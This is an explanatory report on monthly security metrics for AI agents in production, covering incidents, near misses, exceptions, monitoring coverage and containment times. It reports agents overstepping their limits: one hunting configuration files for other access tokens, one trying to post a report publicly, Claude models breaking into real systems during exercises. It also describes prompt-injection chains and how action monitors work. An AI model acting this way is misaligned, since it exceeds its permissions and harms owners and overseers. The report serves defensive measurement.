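# Security metrics for AI agents in production: monthly indicators, exceptions and near misses

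## What does it mean to measure the security of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that acts through tools. It may run commands in a shell, open web pages, send email or change records in a database. A security metric for agents is a figure that an organisation collects in the same way each month to judge whether its agents are becoming more or less likely to cause harm, through either their own errors or an attacker's actions. Security teams have long kept such figures on servers and staff accounts. Agents are harder to measure because an agent chooses its next step as it works, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do.

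### How an agent acts

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use Claude, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that an agent works in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, an agent given the receipts from a business trip reads each photo, works out the amount and category, and files the claim in the company's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill as too high, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy.

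An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the instructions and guardrails around it (the harness), the tools, and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. A change to the harness, tools or environment can change the risk even when the model stays the same, so a security metric has to cover the whole deployed agent.

Each use of a tool is a tool call. A consequential action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as filing the claim, as opposed to reading a receipt. Permissions determine which calls go ahead. In Anthropic's apps, a user can set an action to run always, to need approval, or never to run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a finer scheme for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder,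 since a person can review the edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to a second AI model, which allows or blocks each one in place of a human approver. Software that checks an agent's actions this way is called a monitor.

### Why damage can look healthy

Microsoft describes a case in which the usual health metrics for a software service (uptime, response time and error rate) stay normal while documents leak. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page that contains hidden instructions and passes the text back. The email agent treats the text as trusted input and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Every request in the chain succeeds, so the error rate doesn't rise. The error rate can even rise when agents become safer, if a company tightens permissions and its logs record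 each blocked call as a failure.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists operational monitoring (does the service run consistently?) separately from security monitoring (is it open to attack or misuse?). The researchers, who work at NIST, the US standards agency, drew these categories from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The security category would arguably leave out an agent that deletes the wrong files with no attacker involved. The metrics discussed here cover such losses whether or not there was an attacker, because the owner loses the files either way.

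### Four causes of dangerous actions

A dangerous action is one that could cause harm and that a fully informed owner would not have authorised. Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons an agent might take one.

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens.
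- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach. It might treat a shared resource as one set up for testing, and wipe it.
- **Prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email containing an order to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to an outside address.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

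The engineers had not seen the fourth cause in practice when they drew up this list. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that do not fit the list well. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises. Their prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models, to varying degrees, discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued the task despite the risk of harm. However, it found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so by the engineers' definitions these cases are closer to overeagerness than to the fourth cause.

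A single label may be the wrong way to describe an incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) trace each incident through a chain of causes: how developers trained and built the system, the task, tools and information it had, and the error it then made. On this view, a successful prompt injection has at least two causes: a hostile web page and weak filtering of what the agent reads. Access to tools the task didn't require is often a third. One label per event is easier to count each month, but the chain is more useful for deciding what to fix.

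### Incidents, near misses and exceptions

In this report, an incident is an event in which an agent's action, or an attack through an agent, caused real harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, but a last safeguard or luck prevented it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and a monitor blocked it.

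Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident. Their own working definition includes both harm and near misses. The OECD separates the two and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". A month with one harmful event and ten near misses therefore has eleven incidents under Wei and Heim's definition but one under the OECD's.

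An exception lets an agent run without a control that a security rule requires. It is formal if someone has approved and recorded it, often in return for a substitute safeguard, called a compensating control. It is de facto if it arises from settings or habit. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In a company whose rules require those checks, each such session is a de facto exception.

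Coverage is the share of agents or actions to which a control or monitor applies. For example, Anthropic found that 80% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. This figure does not measure how well the safeguards work.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, and it forms the denominator of a rate. The choice of denominator can affect the rate more than anything else. In its first search for the security-exercise incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one per 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, although the models had not become safer. Most of the added transcripts offered no opportunity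 for a break-in, and only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

One case from Anthropic's internal log shows how much the headings depend on circumstances. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. Anthropic would have its monitor block the command, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. The variations below are hypothetical.

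| Circumstances | Heading |
|---|---|
| The command destroyed the only copy of a colleague's unfinished work | Incident |
| The command ran, but the colleague happened to have a full copy | Near miss, through luck |
| The monitor, as the last safeguard, blocked the command | Near miss, through a safeguard |
| The user did mean the server branches, all of them obsolete, and the monitor blocked the command | False positive: a harmless action blocked |
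| The user did mean the server branches, and the command ran | Ordinary work, which counts only towards exposure |
| The user had switched off a required permission check | De facto exception, in addition to any heading above |

The agent issues the same command in every row, so a log of commands can't show which row applies. Someone has to find out what the user meant and who else relied on the branches. Even the cause can be disputed. Anthropic attributes its logged deletion of remote branches to overeagerness, but also to a misinterpreted instruction, and it lists wrongly assuming that someone else's branch belongs to the agent as an honest mistake.

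### State, control performance and outcome

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (2024) starts from what an organisation needs to know: which controls it has in place, whether they produce the desired results, and how they affect the organisation and its risks. These questions lead to three kinds of metric for agents.

State metrics describe what agents are allowed to do, such as the share of agents that can send email outside the company without approval. Control performance metrics describe what the safeguards catch, such as the share of planted dangerous actions that a monitor blocks (how far to trust that figure is a separate question). Outcome metrics show what went wrong, such as incidents, lost records and days spent on recovery. NIST divides measures into four types. Its implementation, effectiveness and impact measures correspond roughly to state, control performance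 and outcome, respectively. Its efficiency measures, such as the mean time to fix a vulnerability, fit best under control performance.

NIST also reserves the word "measure" for numbers that keep their meaning outside the assessment that produced them, such as 98% of authorised accounts belonging to current employees. A maturity score of "level 3" is not a measure in this sense because the 3 stands for a set of qualities. The same applies to the red and amber lights on many security dashboards.

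A company needs all three kinds because each is ambiguous on its own. If a monitor blocks twice as many actions as it did the month before, the agents may be attempting more dangerous things, the monitor may have improved, or the agents may have done twice as much work.

A second distinction, between lagging and leading indicators, comes from workplace safety. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, defines lagging indicators as measures of the occurrence and frequency of past events, such as injuries. Its guide for employers describes leading indicators as proactive, preventive and predictive measures of how well safety work is performing. Incident counts are lagging indicators, while metrics of state and control performance can be leading ones because a company can notice, for example, that the number of agents with access to its payment system has doubled before any money goes missing. Near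 misses have features of both, since they are past events that people treat as warnings of worse ones.

An indicator is predictive only if it changes before the level of actual harm does, and a company can check this only if it has suffered enough harm to make the comparison.

### Two difficulties

Serious failures are rare, which is the first of two difficulties in measuring the security of AI agents. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions to be irreversible, though it warned that a single error among the riskier actions can still have significant consequences. Even the developer of a widely used agent has few real failures to study. To test its monitor, Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own staff but only 52 real overeager actions, because each of those required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone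 to capture and label it. With numbers this small, one more or one fewer event in a month can look like a trend.

The second difficulty is that whether an action is harmful depends on its setting. Anthropic observes that the same push of code to a repository "can be routine or an exfiltration depending on where it lands". On Anthropic's ten-point scale of harm, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7, though an agent might do both with very similar commands. In the security exercises, attacking the target was the assignment, but the same steps became a break-in once the target turned out to be a real company's system.

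The two difficulties make each other worse. Because failures are rare, there is reason to pool data from many agents or companies until there are enough failures to count. But because failures also depend on the setting, the pooled events may not be alike. Participants in workshops reported by Rao and colleagues complained that metrics tied to one use case are hard to build into common tools. They also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. For agents, it is easier to get totals of tool calls and blocked actions than to find out what the user intended or who owned the thing that the agent changed.

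### An invented company

A worked example helps to show what conclusions such figures can and cannot support. The company and all its numbers are invented. It has 200 known agents, which together make 1,000,000 tool calls a month, 100,000 of them consequential actions. Forty of the agents hold an exception.

The average agent therefore makes 5,000 tool calls a month, 500 of them consequential. This 10% share is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.8% for irreversible actions, because consequential actions include reversible ones, such as changing a database record that someone can change back.

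Suppose the company has one incident in a month, which is one per million tool calls or ten per million consequential actions. If the agents read an extra million files the next month and again have one incident, the first rate halves and the second stays the same. The second rate is the better guide here because reading those files changed nothing outside the agents' workspaces. Consequential actions are still an imperfect denominator, since reading can expose an agent to prompt injection.

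The 40 agents with exceptions make up 20% of the known agents, but their share of the consequential actions could be far higher or lower, depending on how busy they are and what they do. The figure of 200 covers only the agents the company knows about. If an employee has connected another agent to the customer database without registering it, its tool calls are missing from the million.

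## Which indicators belong in a monthly report?

A company with 200 agents can easily collect hundreds of figures about them, most of which would never change a decision. NIST suggests including a quantitative metric only if it directly shows how a valid control performs or tracks a material risk to the organisation's objectives, and adds that at the start "less is often more".

NIST's guide also lists the characteristics of a good measure. It should be accurate, reflect the security objective in question, and have a standard unit and a fixed date or period. Anyone who repeats the collection under identical conditions should get the same result, so a count of "high-risk agents" is not a good measure if two reviewers would rate the same agent differently.

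NIST recommends keeping a written record for each measure so that figures stay comparable over time. The record lists the formula, scope, data source, target and frequency, and the people who own, collect and use the data. Scope needs particular care with agents. If a company starts counting the coding assistants on its employees' laptops, its total number of agents may double overnight, and every per-agent figure will change too.

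### Activity counts

The easiest figures to collect are counts of work done, such as alerts closed, tests run or policies written. In a 2026 opinion article for ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, Ali Nouman argues that these figures can improve while a company's exposure grows. They are based on the assumptions that assets are stable and attackers are human, and Nouman thinks neither holds once a company uses AI widely. In *12 KPIs to Prove Your AI Agent Security Program Works in 2026*, a list from the security vendor Akto, Rushali similarly objects that a dashboard with 10,000 completed tests does not show whether any of them found something significant. A target for the number of tests would make this problem worse, because a team can meet it by repeating the easy ones. A company still needs activity counts, mainly as denominators for calculating rates.

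The candidate set below has no row for blocked actions because, although each one looks like a success, the count doesn't show how many blocks were correct. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a system that checks agents' actions in production, uses allow and block rates to find examples worth investigating, but warns that they are not estimates of false-positive or false-negative rates. Estimating those requires examples whose correct label is already known or that someone has judged independently.

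### Twelve candidates

Published proposals overlap a good deal. The ISACA article recommends that companies report how complete their AI inventory is and how fast the number of non-human identities (the accounts and keys that software uses) is growing. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) proposes that boards track the number of production agents with their owners, permissions, tools and audit status, along with privileged non-human identities, stale secrets, and the mean time to detect and contain a compromised identity. Rushali adds policy violations and "orphaned" agents, which keep credentials they no longer need. The overlap shows what practitioners worry about, but it is not evidence that these figures predict incidents.

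The table combines these proposals with measures from the research literature. Exceptions and near misses need their own rows, but counting them raises separate problems.

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Good direction | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | Registered agents ÷ estimated total | Agent register, network search | Up | Nobody knows the true total |
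| Monitoring coverage | Consequential actions that a monitor checks ÷ all consequential actions | Monitor logs, tool logs | Up | A weak monitor counts as much as a good one |
| Agents without an owner | Registered agents with no current employee responsible ÷ registered agents | Agent register, staff list | Down | One manager may be the nominal owner of a hundred agents |
| Excess privilege | Permissions unused for 90 days ÷ permissions granted | Access system, tool logs | Down | A harmless permission counts as much as a dangerous one |
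| Credential age | Credentials older than 90 days ÷ live credentials, with the age of the oldest | Credential store | Down | A new key can carry the same excessive access as the old one |
| Dormant agents | Agents with a live credential but no tool call for 90 days ÷ registered agents | Credential store, tool logs | Down | A scheduled task can make an abandoned agent look active |
| Policy-violation rate | Consequential actions that broke a rule ÷ consequential actions checked | Monitor logs, human review | Down | Better logging raises it |
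| Out-of-role action rate | Executed actions outside the agent's role ÷ executed actions | Tool logs, role definitions | Down | A looser role definition lowers it |
| Severity-critical events | Count, with a separate account of each | Alerts, staff reports | Down | A narrow definition keeps it at zero |
| Time to detect | Time found − time begun (median and slowest) | Event records | Down | It leaves out events that nobody found |
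| Time to contain | Time contained − time begun (median and slowest, in drills) | Drill records | Down | Staff may be expecting the drill |
| Unsafe action rate | Test scenarios with a violation ÷ scenarios run | Test results | Down | Easy scenarios lower it |

The 90-day limits are only examples. ServiceNow's *Security & privacy tab in AI Control Tower* (2025), the documentation for a commercial dashboard, uses the same period to define a dormant agent. The product then creates a clean-up task and assigns it to the agent's owner. If the agent has no owner, presumably nobody will do the task, so it makes sense to read the dormancy and ownership figures together.

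Inventory coverage is hard to measure because a company can't count the agents it doesn't know about. Rushali's formula divides by a "best estimate" of the total. One way to estimate the total, also used to count wild animals, is to compare two independent lists. Suppose the invented company searches part of its network traffic and finds 92 agents, of which 80 (87%) are in its register of 200. If the register contains the same share of all agents, the total is 200 × 92 ÷ 80 = 230. This is probably too low, since an agent that runs under an employee's personal account is likely to be missing from both lists.

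A simple count of excess privileges gives an unused right to read the staff handbook the same weight as an unused right to make payments. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes privilege-escalation distance, a measure that avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of steps, on a map of the system, from any untrusted input (such as incoming email) to any privileged action (such as a payment). A longer distance means more barriers for an attacker. But each step normally counts as one, so an approval that a manager grants without looking adds as much distance as a careful one.

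Average age is a poor summary of credentials because an agent that obtains a new token every hour can bring the average close to zero while a five-year-old administrator key stays in use. These new tokens also lower the share of credentials over the age limit, so the table includes the age of the oldest credential as well.

The policy-violation rate depends on what agents record. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a system that checks the records of agents' runs for violations. Many agents did not explicitly record events such as a user's consent or a change of permissions. When the researchers had agents record policy-relevant observations in a structured form, the share of violations that the system caught rose to 79.8% overall. A company that makes a similar change to its logging should expect its violation rate to rise, even if its agents behave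 the same way. The system also raised false alarms on one benchmark, where it flagged 5 of the 51 runs that a panel of language models had labelled free of violations. The paper names unstructured information and ambiguous policy exceptions as causes of such errors.

### Rates per scenario, per action and per agent

Dehghantanha's survey gives exact definitions for four measures that a monthly report might use:

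- The unsafe action rate is the number of test scenarios in which the agent takes a policy-violating action, divided by the number of scenarios.
- The policy adherence rate is the number of executed actions that comply with policy, divided by the number of executed actions.
- The out-of-role action rate is the number of executed actions that the agent's role does not allow, divided by the number of executed actions. A written contract specifies which actions and parameters the role allows.
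- The time to contain is the moment of containment, by an automatic shut-off or an operator, minus the moment the incident started. Dehghantanha recommends the median and the slowest percentiles over a series of drills.

According to Dehghantanha, the policy adherence rate is roughly 100% minus the unsafe action rate only in adversarial tests with a single action per scenario. With longer scenarios, one agent can have both a higher policy adherence rate and a higher unsafe action rate than another.

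Suppose two agents each go through 100 scenarios of 20 actions. Agent A commits one violation in each of ten scenarios. Agent B commits none in 98 scenarios, but every action in the other two is a violation, for a total of 40. The unsafe action rate, measured here as the share of scenarios with at least one violation, is 10% for A and 2% for B, so A looks five times worse. The policy adherence rate, the share of actions that follow policy, is 99.5% for A and 98% for B, so B looks worse, with four times as many violations. An attacker with only one attempt would rather face A, but if a single successful attack can do unlimited damage, B's two complete failures may be the greater worry.

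Metrics with similar names can also have different formulas. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, defines "unsafe-action rate" as the proportion of executed or recommended actions in a session that break safety constraints or authorisation policy. By that definition, agent A scores 0.5%, not 10%. A company comparing two suppliers on their "unsafe action rate" needs to see both formulas first.

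The rate of human intervention also depends on whether it is measured per task or per step. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent design and evaluation, gives separate formulas for the two. If an agent starts taking twice as many steps per task but needs the same amount of help with each task, its interventions per step halve.

In production there are no scenarios to count, so the choice is mostly between counting actions and counting agents. Suppose the invented company's monitors check 70,000 of its 100,000 consequential actions and find 150 violations, or 0.21%. One agent stuck in a loop committed 120 of them, and ten other agents committed three each. The company repairs the looping agent. Next month it finds 60 violations among another 70,000 checked actions, or 0.09%, committed by 40 different agents. The rate per action has fallen by more than half, but the number of agents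 with a violation has risen from 11 to 40.

Both changes are real. The rate per action shows how often something goes wrong, and the number of agents shows how widespread the cause is, which matters if all 40 received the same faulty update. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, so the looping agent could count as either 1 incident or 120. A sensible report would give the number of violating actions, the number of agents and the number of distinct causes.

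*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation study of software delivery, requires every ratio to appear with its numerator and denominator. The same precaution helps in a monthly report, because "0.09%" could come from 60 violations or from 6,000. Writing "60 of 70,000" gives the actual count and also lets readers notice when the rate fell only because the denominator grew.

The meaning of the out-of-role action rate depends on whether the company enforces role contracts by technical means. If it does, agents can't execute actions outside their role, so the rate should be zero and anything higher points to a gap in enforcement. In a company that only writes the contracts down, the rate measures how often agents act outside their roles.

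### Severe events and the zero-tolerance rule

Mirto and colleagues point out that an unweighted rate can hide rare but severe events. They recommend publishing it alongside a severity-weighted rate and a separate count of severity-critical events. For those critical events, they consider a zero-tolerance rule more suitable than a rate.

They separate two questions that people tend to mix up when they use a threshold. The first is whether to block the action an agent is about to take. An action that breaks a hard constraint should be blocked at once, however well the agent has behaved so far. The second is how often the agent acts unsafely in the long run, which is a statistical inference that takes many observations. A rate threshold applies to the second question, and crossing it can trigger closer supervision or a new round of validation.

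In a constructed case about industrial machinery, an agent works from a copy of a motor drive's settings made before a firmware update, and recommends raising the current limit and restarting. The system blocks the recommendation because it is outside the safe range. It is also the second unsafe recommendation out of 25 in the session, a rate of 8% against an illustrative threshold of 2%, so the system escalates the case. But 25 recommendations are too few to estimate the long-run rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 25%, and even that is too narrow, because it treats the recommendations as independent when they all come from one session.

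A single threshold can't do both jobs. In a window of 25 actions, one unsafe action is already 4%, so even a trivial breach exceeds a 2% threshold. Across the invented company's 70,000 checked actions, the same threshold would allow 1,400 violations before anyone had to respond. The paper's thresholds are examples, not recommendations, but any fixed percentage has this problem when the number of actions varies.

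A zero-tolerance rule depends on its list of severity-critical events. The invented company might include unapproved changes to payment details, customer data sent outside the company, deletion of production data without a backup, and any attempt by an agent to disable its own logging. Staff will soon stop treating alerts as urgent if the list is too long, but a list that is too short will leave out events they need to know about. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes sorting failures by severity automatically, using an adaptation of failure mode and effects analysis, a method that safety engineers use to rank the ways a machine can fail. A person would no longer need to classify each failure, but someone would still have to decide in advance what counts as severe in each setting.

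Zero tolerance here means that every such event gets an immediate response and its own investigation, not that the company expects none.

### Time to detect and time to contain

NIST defines mean time to detect as the average time that a problem exists before it is found. Suppose the invented company finds five security events in a month, after 2 minutes, 10 minutes, 40 minutes, 6 hours and 19 days. The mean is almost four days, although four of the five took six hours or less. The median is 40 minutes, which doesn't show that one event took 19 days to find. With so few events, it is better to report the median, the slowest time and the number of events.

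The figure can also get worse because detection has improved. If staff found the 19-day event only because they had started searching older logs, the company is better off than before, but its mean has gone up. Undetected events have no detection time, so they can't affect the figure.

People still detect many incidents themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. The analysis covered service incidents in general, so the share for agent security could be quite different. If it is nearly as high, time to detect depends heavily on whether employees notice problems and know whom to tell.

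Opinions differ on whether response times are worth measuring when agents act in seconds. The ISACA article lists mean time to respond among the activity measures that reassure without showing the real exposure. Rushali defends time measures as trends because an agent can make hundreds of decisions in the few minutes before anyone notices, so each minute saved matters more than it used to.

The value of time measures seems to depend on the kind of harm. They are useful for harm that continues or spreads. If an agent has been copying customer emails to an outside address for 19 days, stopping it on the first day would have prevented most of the damage. But if an agent deletes a database with one command, the loss is complete before any response can begin. Only prevention would have helped, so time measures are almost no use for harm that takes a single step.

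A company could record how many actions an agent took before containment, as well as how many minutes passed, because agents work at different speeds. An agent that makes a call every two seconds makes 90 calls in three minutes and 1,350 in 45 minutes. A slower agent might make five in 45 minutes.

The definitions of response times also need checking, because they can start at different points. Dehghantanha's formula measures time to contain from the start of the incident, so it already includes time to detect, and adding the two would count the detection time twice. Rushali's "time to remediate" starts at detection.

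Drills have the advantage of an exactly known start time. Dehghantanha suggests introducing a harmless but detectable fault, such as a prompt that sends an agent into an endless loop, and timing the automatic shut-off. Few companies will run enough drills to estimate a 95th percentile. With ten drills, the slowest result is the best available guide to how long a shut-off could take, though the worst case may be much slower.

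### Alerts, monthly reviews and quarterly tests

NIST advises collecting data as often as the thing being measured changes, and reporting it as often as outside rules and readers require. For agents, this suggests three timescales. A critical-severity event should raise an alert at once, because a monthly report would come too late to limit the damage. Permissions, credentials, ownership and violation rates can be reviewed monthly. Network searches for unregistered agents, containment drills and full sets of test scenarios take staff time, so running them once a quarter is more realistic.

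Rushali objects that agents change daily, so a quarterly indicator is useless by the time it arrives. This is a fair criticism of figures that a company could read from its logs every day. It is less convincing for drills and network searches, which partly serve to check whether the daily figures can be trusted. If a search finds 12 unregistered agents, every earlier figure left them out, however often the company updated it.

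Security tests should run at least quarterly, because a new model or tool can immediately make the last test obsolete. Dehghantanha recommends running them automatically whenever the system changes and blocking a release if the results get worse. In the survey's example, a release is blocked if the unsafe action rate for any type of attack rises by more than two percentage points.

That gate needs more trials than one might expect. The survey gives 100 trials per type of attack as an example of a test budget. Suppose an agent's true unsafe action rate stays at 5%. If it is tested in two successive runs of 100 independent trials, the second run will come out more than two points higher by chance about one time in five. A company that tests ten types of attack would then block most of its harmless updates. Dehghantanha also asks for confidence intervals. A gate that used them would raise fewer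 false alarms, but it would need more trials to catch a small deterioration.

### One month at the invented company

The figures below are invented. They are based on the register as it stood before the network search, and on the assumption that all of the month's million tool calls were executed.

| Rhythm | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate alert | Severity-critical events | 1 |
| Monthly review | Monitoring coverage | 70,000 of 100,000 consequential actions (70%) |
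| | Agents without an owner | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| | Excess privilege | 900 of 2,400 permissions (37.5%) |
| | Credential age | 48 of 320 over 90 days (15%), oldest 410 days |
| | Dormant agents | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| | Policy-violation rate | 150 of 70,000 checked actions (0.21%), from 11 agents |
| | Out-of-role action rate | 400 of 1,000,000 executed actions (0.04%) |
| | Time to detect | Median 40 minutes, slowest 19 days, 5 events |
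| Quarterly test | Inventory coverage | 200 of an estimated 230 agents (87%) |
| | Time to contain | Median 3 minutes, slowest 45 minutes, 10 drills |
| | Unsafe action rate | 12 of 400 scenarios (3%) |

The critical-severity event was an unapproved change to a supplier's bank details. A clerk noticed it six hours later, before any payment went out. It is one of 150 violations, so it hardly affects the violation rate, but it probably deserves investigation more than any other event in the table.

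Monitoring coverage is the most worrying of the monthly figures. Coverage is 90% when measured by number of agents (180 of 200), but the 20 unmonitored agents are the company's busiest. They carry out 30,000 of the consequential actions, an average of 1,500 each, compared with about 390 for each monitored agent.

The gap also affects the violation rate. If the company divided its 150 violations by all 100,000 consequential actions, it would get 0.15% instead of 0.21%, but this assumes that none of the 30,000 unchecked actions was a violation. The company could then lower its reported rate further by switching off more monitors, because it would detect fewer violations.

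There is no accepted norm for judging whether the 0.21% in this table is high, and a company with stricter rules would get a higher figure from identical behaviour. In the first month, the numbers are mainly useful as a baseline for the company's later months, provided the definitions stay the same.

### A single score for the board

Directors who receive twelve indicators may well ask for a single indicator instead, and some products provide one. ServiceNow's dashboard has an "AI asset security score" that reflects access problems, privileged agents and dormant systems, averaged across all the assets on a list. Users can see how each asset affects the score. They can also mute an asset to remove it from the calculation, for example when fixing the problem would be a risky change.

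An average of this kind can hide a severe weakness. A score might give each of the invented company's 200 agents 100 points if it has no known problem and 0 if it has a serious one. If the only agent with a problem can make payments without approval, the company scores 99.5. If someone mutes that agent, the company's score rises to 100, but the agent can still make the payments. Muting works like an exception to a security rule, but it also removes the evidence from the headline figure.

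ServiceNow's documentation tells users not to rely solely on the score. Weighting the agents by importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights, and changing them could look like a change in security. If a board insists on a single number, the report should show the worst individual result and the list of muted assets next to that number.

### When an indicator becomes a target

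People try to improve the figures they are judged on, and often the quickest way to do so does nothing for security. A manager can bring the number of agents without an owner to zero by listing one person as the owner of all of them. A team can lower its out-of-role action rate by writing broader roles, or reduce the average age of its credentials by replacing every key with a new one that has the same excessive access. People can do these things without being dishonest, since broader roles, for instance, may look like a sensible way to stop false alarms.

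NIST gives a similar example from staff training. In a phishing test, a company sends its employees fake scam emails. A badly designed test may produce a better success rate but reveal less about whether employees would recognise a well-designed one. Agent tests have the same weakness. If the team responsible for the unsafe action rate also picks the scenarios, it has a reason to keep the ones its agents already pass.

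One remedy is to have different people collect the data and own it. NIST recommends this where possible, though it accepts that small organisations may not manage it. Dehghantanha applies the principle to machines as well, saying that the system under test should never grade itself and that people should check a sample of the automatic labels, for example 10–20%. Reading indicators in pairs also helps. A fall in credential age is more believable if excess privilege falls too, and a lower violation rate means more if monitoring coverage has not dropped.

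The number of severity-critical events is the most dangerous indicator to turn into a target, because it depends on people's willingness to report them. If the invented company gave its managers a bonus for each month without such an event, the clerk who noticed the changed bank details might come under pressure to correct the record and say nothing. It would be safer to judge managers on how quickly they report an event and whether they fix its cause.

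## How are exceptions counted, and how do they change the other figures?

A company can improve some of its indicators by granting exceptions. If an agent with an approved exception counts as compliant, each approval can raise the compliance rate even though the agent still runs without the required control. Readers therefore need to know how many exceptions exist, how long they have lasted and how much of the agents' work they cover.

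### From request to closure

*Control 3.12*, updated in February 2026, sets out a detailed procedure for agent exceptions. It is part of a framework on GitHub for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's business software, and it has no official standing. The framework sorts agents into three zones (personal, team and enterprise) and sets the strictest terms for enterprise agents, which deal with customers or regulated work.

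Suppose the invented company has a rule that agents may connect only to outside addresses on an approved list. A purchasing agent needs to visit the websites of new suppliers, which aren't on the list. On the enterprise terms, its exception would go through these steps:

1. The agent's owner files a request with a business justification, a risk assessment and a proposed compensating control. For example, an employee might review the agent's outside connections every day.
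2. A manager, a compliance officer and the chief information security officer each approve or refuse the request. Nobody may approve their own.
3. Someone verifies that the compensating control is in place.
4. The exception runs for up to 30 days, and the company checks during that time that the compensating control still works.
5. Seven days before it expires, the owner and the approvers get an alert. The owner either fixes the underlying problem or applies for a renewal, with a new risk assessment and evidence that a fix is under way or still not feasible.
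6. After two renewals, or 90 days in all, any further renewal goes to an executive. When the exception closes, the owner records what the company fixed.

An exception can last 60 days at a time for a team agent and 90 for a personal agent. Some exceptions have their own limits. An agent that skips the approval process to meet a regulatory deadline gets 14 days and a review afterwards. In a security emergency, staff can suspend a policy first and document the exception later, so a company may have to revise the previous month's exception count.

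The procedure contradicts itself in places. Its flow chart puts the compensating control after approval, but the enterprise terms require verifying it before approval. Verifying first is safer, because otherwise the agent could run for days with neither the original control nor the substitute. The procedure also requires approvers to be independent of the requesting business unit, which is hard to reconcile with having a manager as the first approver. A company that adopts the procedure would have to resolve these conflicts before it could count "properly approved" exceptions.

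### What the register records

The register in *Control 3.12* has 20 fields. The table groups them and adds the monthly figures that each group makes possible.

| Fields | What a company can calculate from them |
|---|---|
| Exception number, agent name, zone, type of exception | Exceptions by kind of agent and kind of departure |
| Request date, requester, justification, risk assessment | New requests, and reasons that keep recurring |
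| Three approvers, with a date for each approval | Time to approval, and missing approvals |
| Compensating controls | Exceptions with no substitute safeguard |
| Status (pending, approved, denied, expired or closed) | Open exceptions, and the share of requests refused |
| Expiry date, number of renewals | Share past expiry, and repeated renewals |
| Closure date and reason | Closures, and how many of them followed a real fix |

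The register lacks a few useful fields. It records the type of exception, such as "policy override", but has no separate field for the rule the agent is departing from. It identifies the agent by a typed name, which may change. A permanent identifier would let the company match the exception to the agent's logs. The register also has no field for the date when someone verified the compensating control. NHIMG's *What should teams do when an AI initiative falls outside policy?*, an unsigned page of advice on the identities that software and AI agents use, also recommends recording the sensitivity of the data and who has authority to accept the risk. If a team can't name an owner or a compensating control, the page advises pausing the project instead of approving an exception.

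### Which of the cited US rules are still in force

*Control 3.12* cites four US sources as reasons for keeping a register, but two are no longer in effect. Both were guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on models. On 17 April 2026, about ten weeks after *Control 3.12* was last updated, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) superseded SR 11-7. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its Bulletin 2011-12 the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

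The replacement excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that failure to comply will not bring supervisory criticism. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve leaves each bank's risk management to decide which controls such systems need. The guidance therefore no longer supports the claim in *Control 3.12* that agents qualifying as models "must have tracked exceptions".

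Newer material for bank examiners mentions exceptions but doesn't require a register. On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examining how banks use AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists control exceptions and incidents among the items a bank's internal reports may include, and notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

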